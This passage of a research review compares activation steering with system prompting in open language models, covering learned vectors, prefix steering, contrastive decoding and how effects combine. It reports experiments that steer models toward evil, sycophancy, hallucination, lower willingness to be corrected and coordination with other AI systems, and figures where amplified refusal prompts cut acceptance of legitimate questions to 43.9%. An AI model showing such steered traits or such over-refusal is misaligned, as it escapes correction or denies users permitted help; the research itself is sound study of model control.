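Here v is the steering vector and a is the overall strength, which the developer chooses. The function λ calculates a separate strength from each token's activations, h, using learned numbers w and c. If c is −2, a token for which h·w is 5 gets a strength of 3, while a token for which h·w is 1 gets a strength of 0 and is unchanged.

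To learn v, w and c, the researchers collected coherent answers that followed the instruction. In the main version, they adjusted v, w and c until steering the model without the instruction produced activations similar to those the instruction produced. They tried steering at one layer and at every layer.

The first test covered three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The researchers adjusted the steering strength until the steered answers were as coherent as the prompted ones, then compared how strongly the two sets showed each trait, scored out of 100.

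| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |
| Standard vector, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Vector trained to imitate the prompt, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| The same with token-specific strengths | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| The same with token-specific strengths | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |

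Varying the steering strength by token clearly helped at a single layer, but it made little difference when the researchers steered every layer. Steering caught up with prompting mainly because of the training and the extra layers. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that when every token is steered equally, later layers partly reshape the effect into the uneven pattern a prompt produces. This may be why token-specific strengths mattered less when every layer was steered.

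On AxBench, where prompting had beaten the original steering methods, the full version scored 0.87 on Gemma-2-2B, compared with 0.73 for prompting, and 1.12 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 1.08. The gain came from answers that expressed the concept more strongly, but on the smaller model the answers also became noticeably less relevant.

The third test used instructions about format and language. The best all-layer version roughly matched prompting on three models but followed only 71.9% of the instructions on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 85.7% for prompting. Some instructions contain a detail that a single vector can't convey, such as the number of sections to write. On the remaining instructions, steering beat prompting on three of the four models.

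These results weaken the claim that prompting is inherently better, but the steering was learned from answers that a prompt had already produced, so it would be hard to use where no prompt works. In all three tests, the model also had to add something to its answer, so the results don't show that the method can keep a forbidden word out.

### Steering only the first few tokens

A prompt comes before the answer but can affect all of it. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, tested whether steering can work the same way. In prefix steering, they add a vector at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes at the next few tokens, then stop. Later tokens attend to the altered ones, so the effect can continue without further edits.

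The mathematical argument relies on attention being a weighted average. Suppose the last token of a request has a weight of 2 and a value of 1, and an added instruction token has a weight of 1 and a value of 4. Together they contribute a weight of 3 and a total of 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6. A single token with a weight of 3 and a value of 2 would contribute the same weight and total.

Zhu and Zhu prove that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give it this combined role. The proof covers only one layer and holds the surrounding activations fixed. The match also gets worse as the attending token changes, and is harder to maintain for longer prompts. The result makes it plausible that brief steering can act like a prompt, but does not prove that the two are equivalent while a model writes.

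The experiments used ordinary steering vectors on four open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights. The tasks were refusing harmful requests, being positive, being polite, and giving the final answer to a maths problem either in a box or in plain text. Steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering every token, with less damage to general ability. In one example, the researchers steered only the last token of a request for help making a synthetic opioid. The model began with "Sorry" and went on to refuse.

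Once a model has written "Sorry", a refusal is the natural continuation, so the effect of brief steering may persist through the words already written rather than through the altered activations. Zhu and Zhu did not distinguish between these explanations. The maths tasks are a harder test because the model has to reason through the problem before it reaches the part with the required format, but brief steering still influenced that format.

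Prompting did well on positivity, politeness and boxed answers, while steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box their answers, so the plain-text instruction has to overcome that tendency. This fits the other evidence that instructions are weakest against strong tendencies, and it suggests that steering may be most useful in those cases.

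### Which activations make a good vector

Steering also depends on where the vector comes from. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (July 2026), Ye, Ran and colleagues compared sources while keeping the rest of the steering procedure the same. They counted an answer as a success only if it showed the intended behaviour and remained readable.

Vectors taken from the last token of a prompt requesting the behaviour, before the model answered, succeeded 47.6% of the time on average. Vectors averaged over answers that already showed the behaviour succeeded 19.8% of the time. The researchers conclude that activations are most useful when the model is about to produce the behaviour.

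They checked this with 16 simple tasks, such as giving the opposite of "big". Vectors taken just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included the answer, "small". Vectors from text that includes the answer can still work for styles, probably because a model partway through a cheerful answer is also about to write more cheerful text. When they removed the "about to" direction from Gemma's vectors for prompts with answers, success fell from 52.1% to 30.5%.

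They also found a way to make the vectors cleaner. For a vector about dogs, one prompt includes an instruction and examples about dogs, then ends with an unfinished sentence such as "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". A second prompt contains only the final question and the unfinished sentence. Subtracting the second prompt's activations from the first's removes much of what comes from the sentence itself. Compared with subtracting ordinary negative examples, this raised the success rate of simple averaged vectors from 60.1% to 86.3% in Gemma-2-9B, from 34.8% to 54.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 58.4% to 72.5% in Qwen2.5-7B.

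These are the best scores from a search over layers and strengths, so a developer should expect somewhat lower ones. But the results may help explain why simple steering did so badly on AxBench, where its vectors came from text that already contained the concept. Prompts can also contribute to steering, since the best vectors here came from prompts that the model was about to follow.

### A strength setting for prompts

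Adjustable strength is one of steering's main attractions, but prompts can have it too. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, used contrastive decoding, which runs the model twice for each token. One run uses the developer's system prompt and the other a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". Each run gives every possible next token a score, and the method exaggerates the difference:

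new score = score with the prompt + α × (score with the prompt − score with the default)

When α is 0, the prompt has its normal effect. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to answer like a six-year-old, and a user asks for the melting point of iron. For simplicity, assume the answer can begin only with an exact figure or with "Really".

| | Default | Child prompt, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
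| Score of the exact figure | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Score of "Really" | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Probability of the exact figure | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

The prompt moves the scores in the right direction but not far enough to change the most likely answer, and contrastive decoding amplifies that shift until the answer changes. Yoon and colleagues used the same principle when they trained Gemma to exaggerate its response to "not".

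Dong and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The gains were largest when the prompt opposed the model's usual helpfulness. Qwen-2.5-14B still solved 91% of the problems when told to imitate a student who is weak at maths. This fell to 31.5% at an α of 1 and 11% at an α of 2. But its accuracy when imitating a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5% at an α of 2.

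For ordinary instructions about format and length, an α of 1 improved strict accuracy in every model, by 1.1 to 8.5 percentage points. The average gain in the paper's table is about 3.1 points, although the text gives 5.2. At an α of 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

The method also made Qwen-2.5-7B less sensitive to wording. Across five versions of the same system prompts, accuracy ranged from about 57% to 64% without amplification and from 65% to 69% with it.

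The tests of specialist chatbots involve something closer to a prohibition, because the system prompt told the model to refuse questions outside its subject. Llama-3.1-8B refused 17.9% of these questions at first and 80.7% at an α of 2. Over the same range, the share of legitimate questions it accepted fell from 98.9% to 43.9%. Dong and colleagues describe acceptance as stable, but it fell in all five models in their table.

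Replacing the default contrast with a prompt that describes the unwanted behaviour largely fixed this. With "an overly helpful assistant that answers every question" as the contrast, Llama accepted 96.2% of legitimate questions and refused 62.8% of irrelevant ones at an α of 3. But it refused only 4.8% of irrelevant questions written to trick it, compared with 30.4% at an α of 2 with the default contrast.

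Contrastive decoding roughly doubles the computation and requires the model's raw scores. It also amplifies a prompt's unwanted effects. If "Do not use the word 'teal'" gives "teal" a higher score than the default does, any positive α raises that score further.

### Whether the effects add up

A developer can also prompt and steer at the same time. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the two effects add on a scale of log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of a behaviour:

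log-odds = starting value + effect of the prompt + effect of steering

Effects that add in log-odds can look uneven as probabilities. Suppose a behaviour starts at 2%, and the prompt and steering each add 2 to its log-odds. Either one alone raises it to about 13%, but together they raise it to about 53%. A small change to either can therefore move the model from rarely showing a behaviour to usually showing it.

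Bigelow and colleagues tested this with prompts containing up to 128 examples of how a character, such as a psychopath or a nihilist, might answer. Their formula predicted Llama-3.1-8B's answers at steering strengths not used to fit it, with an average correlation of 0.98. This strongly supports the formula in that setting, but a long list of examples may not affect a model the way a single instruction does.

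Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, combined steering with system prompts. They gave Gemma-2-9B multiple-choice questions and measured the average probability of the answer that showed each trait. The table shows these probabilities when a prompt opposed a trait and a standard vector promoted it.

| Trait | Neither | Opposing prompt | Steering towards the trait | Both |
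|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to be corrected | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.28 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Coordination with other AI systems | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

The effects of prompting and steering combine, but not always by simply multiplying the odds. For immediate reward, steering alone multiplied the odds by about 14. If it had done the same after the opposing prompt, the probability would have been about 0.13, but it was 0.73. Multiplying the odds worked better when the prompt and the vector agreed. For willingness to be corrected, it gives 0.92, and the actual result was 0.88.

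This is an imperfect test of the formula. Pham and colleagues report the better of two steering strengths, and the better strength may differ between conditions. The figures are also averages over 50 questions, and effects that add exactly on each question may not add in the average.

Heyman and Vandeputte found that adding their single-layer, token-specific steering to a prompt raised compliance with format instructions by 7 to 24 percentage points in four models. In Phi-3-mini, compliance rose from 72.5% to 89.8%, short of the roughly 97% expected if the two methods' separate gains simply added together. Coherence fell by up to 6 points.

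### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison would give both methods the same tuning effort. In AxBench, Wu and colleagues tuned the steering strength for each concept but used a single generated instruction for prompting. Zhu and Zhu chose among nine layers and four strengths, and appear to have used fixed prompts. Zhan and colleagues found that wording alone could change compliance by about 20 percentage points, so researchers should also search over prompts. They could try several wordings and values of α on the same examples they use to tune the steering.

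The methods should also produce equally fluent text. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that as steering gets stronger, its effect levels off but the text becomes sharply more repetitive, so a score that measures only the behaviour can favour a setting that makes the text too repetitive to use. Heyman and Vandeputte meet this fluency condition in their test of traits. Zhu and Zhu partly meet it, since they rejected settings that lost more than a fifth of the model's general ability but did not match the methods exactly.

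Suppressing a behaviour needs to be tested separately from eliciting one, and both Heyman and Vandeputte's tests and Zhu and Zhu's covered only eliciting. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) scored fluency separately and found that prompting and fine-tuning beat steering at adding a concept but failed at removing one. It also found that instruction training makes models more resistant to steering.

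Pham and colleagues found more mixed results. An opposing prompt reduced the preference for immediate reward to 0.01, compared with 0.17 for standard steering, but it had no effect on sycophancy, which steering cut from 0.53 to 0.35. Their prompts mostly described the opposite trait, such as telling the model to be farsighted, so the results don't show how well a plain prohibition would have worked. Karvonen and Marks tested internal suppression in hiring decisions, but only in combination with an anti-bias prompt.

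Few studies cover long conversations. Sampedro Mazon and colleagues compared prompts and steering over many turns, but with few conversations and small models. Zhu and Zhu showed that brief steering can affect the end of a long answer, but they did not show that the effect lasts over several turns.

None of these studies compares the two methods on a leading commercial model. The largest model in Zhu and Zhu's comparison had 32 billion weights. Lu and colleagues edited a 70-billion-weight model but did not compare the edit with a prompt. Larger models may follow instructions better or respond differently to steering.
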